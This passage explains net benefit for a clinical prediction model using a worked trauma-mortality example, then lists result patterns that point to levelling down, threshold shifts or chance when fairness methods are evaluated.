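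Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a model flags 24 of the 32 trauma patients who die and 80 of the 368 who survive. The net benefit is $0.060 - 0.022 = 0.038$. Acting on every patient would give −0.022, so the model is useful at this threshold. A new method that raises the AUROC but leaves the net benefit unchanged may make no difference to care.

Some patterns in the results suggest levelling down or a mere shift of the threshold:

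- The gap between groups shrinks, but the loss of the worst-off group stays the same.
- The loss rises in the group that was doing best, and nobody else gains.
- Worst-group accuracy improves while AUROC does not, and the pooled model does equally well once each group has its own threshold.

Other patterns suggest chance:

- The gain appears in one group on one metric out of many, and nobody named that combination beforehand.
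- A different group comes out worst each time the developer repeats the training.
- The gain is smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the same method.
- The interval excludes zero when the bootstrap resamples predictions, but includes it when the bootstrap resamples patients.
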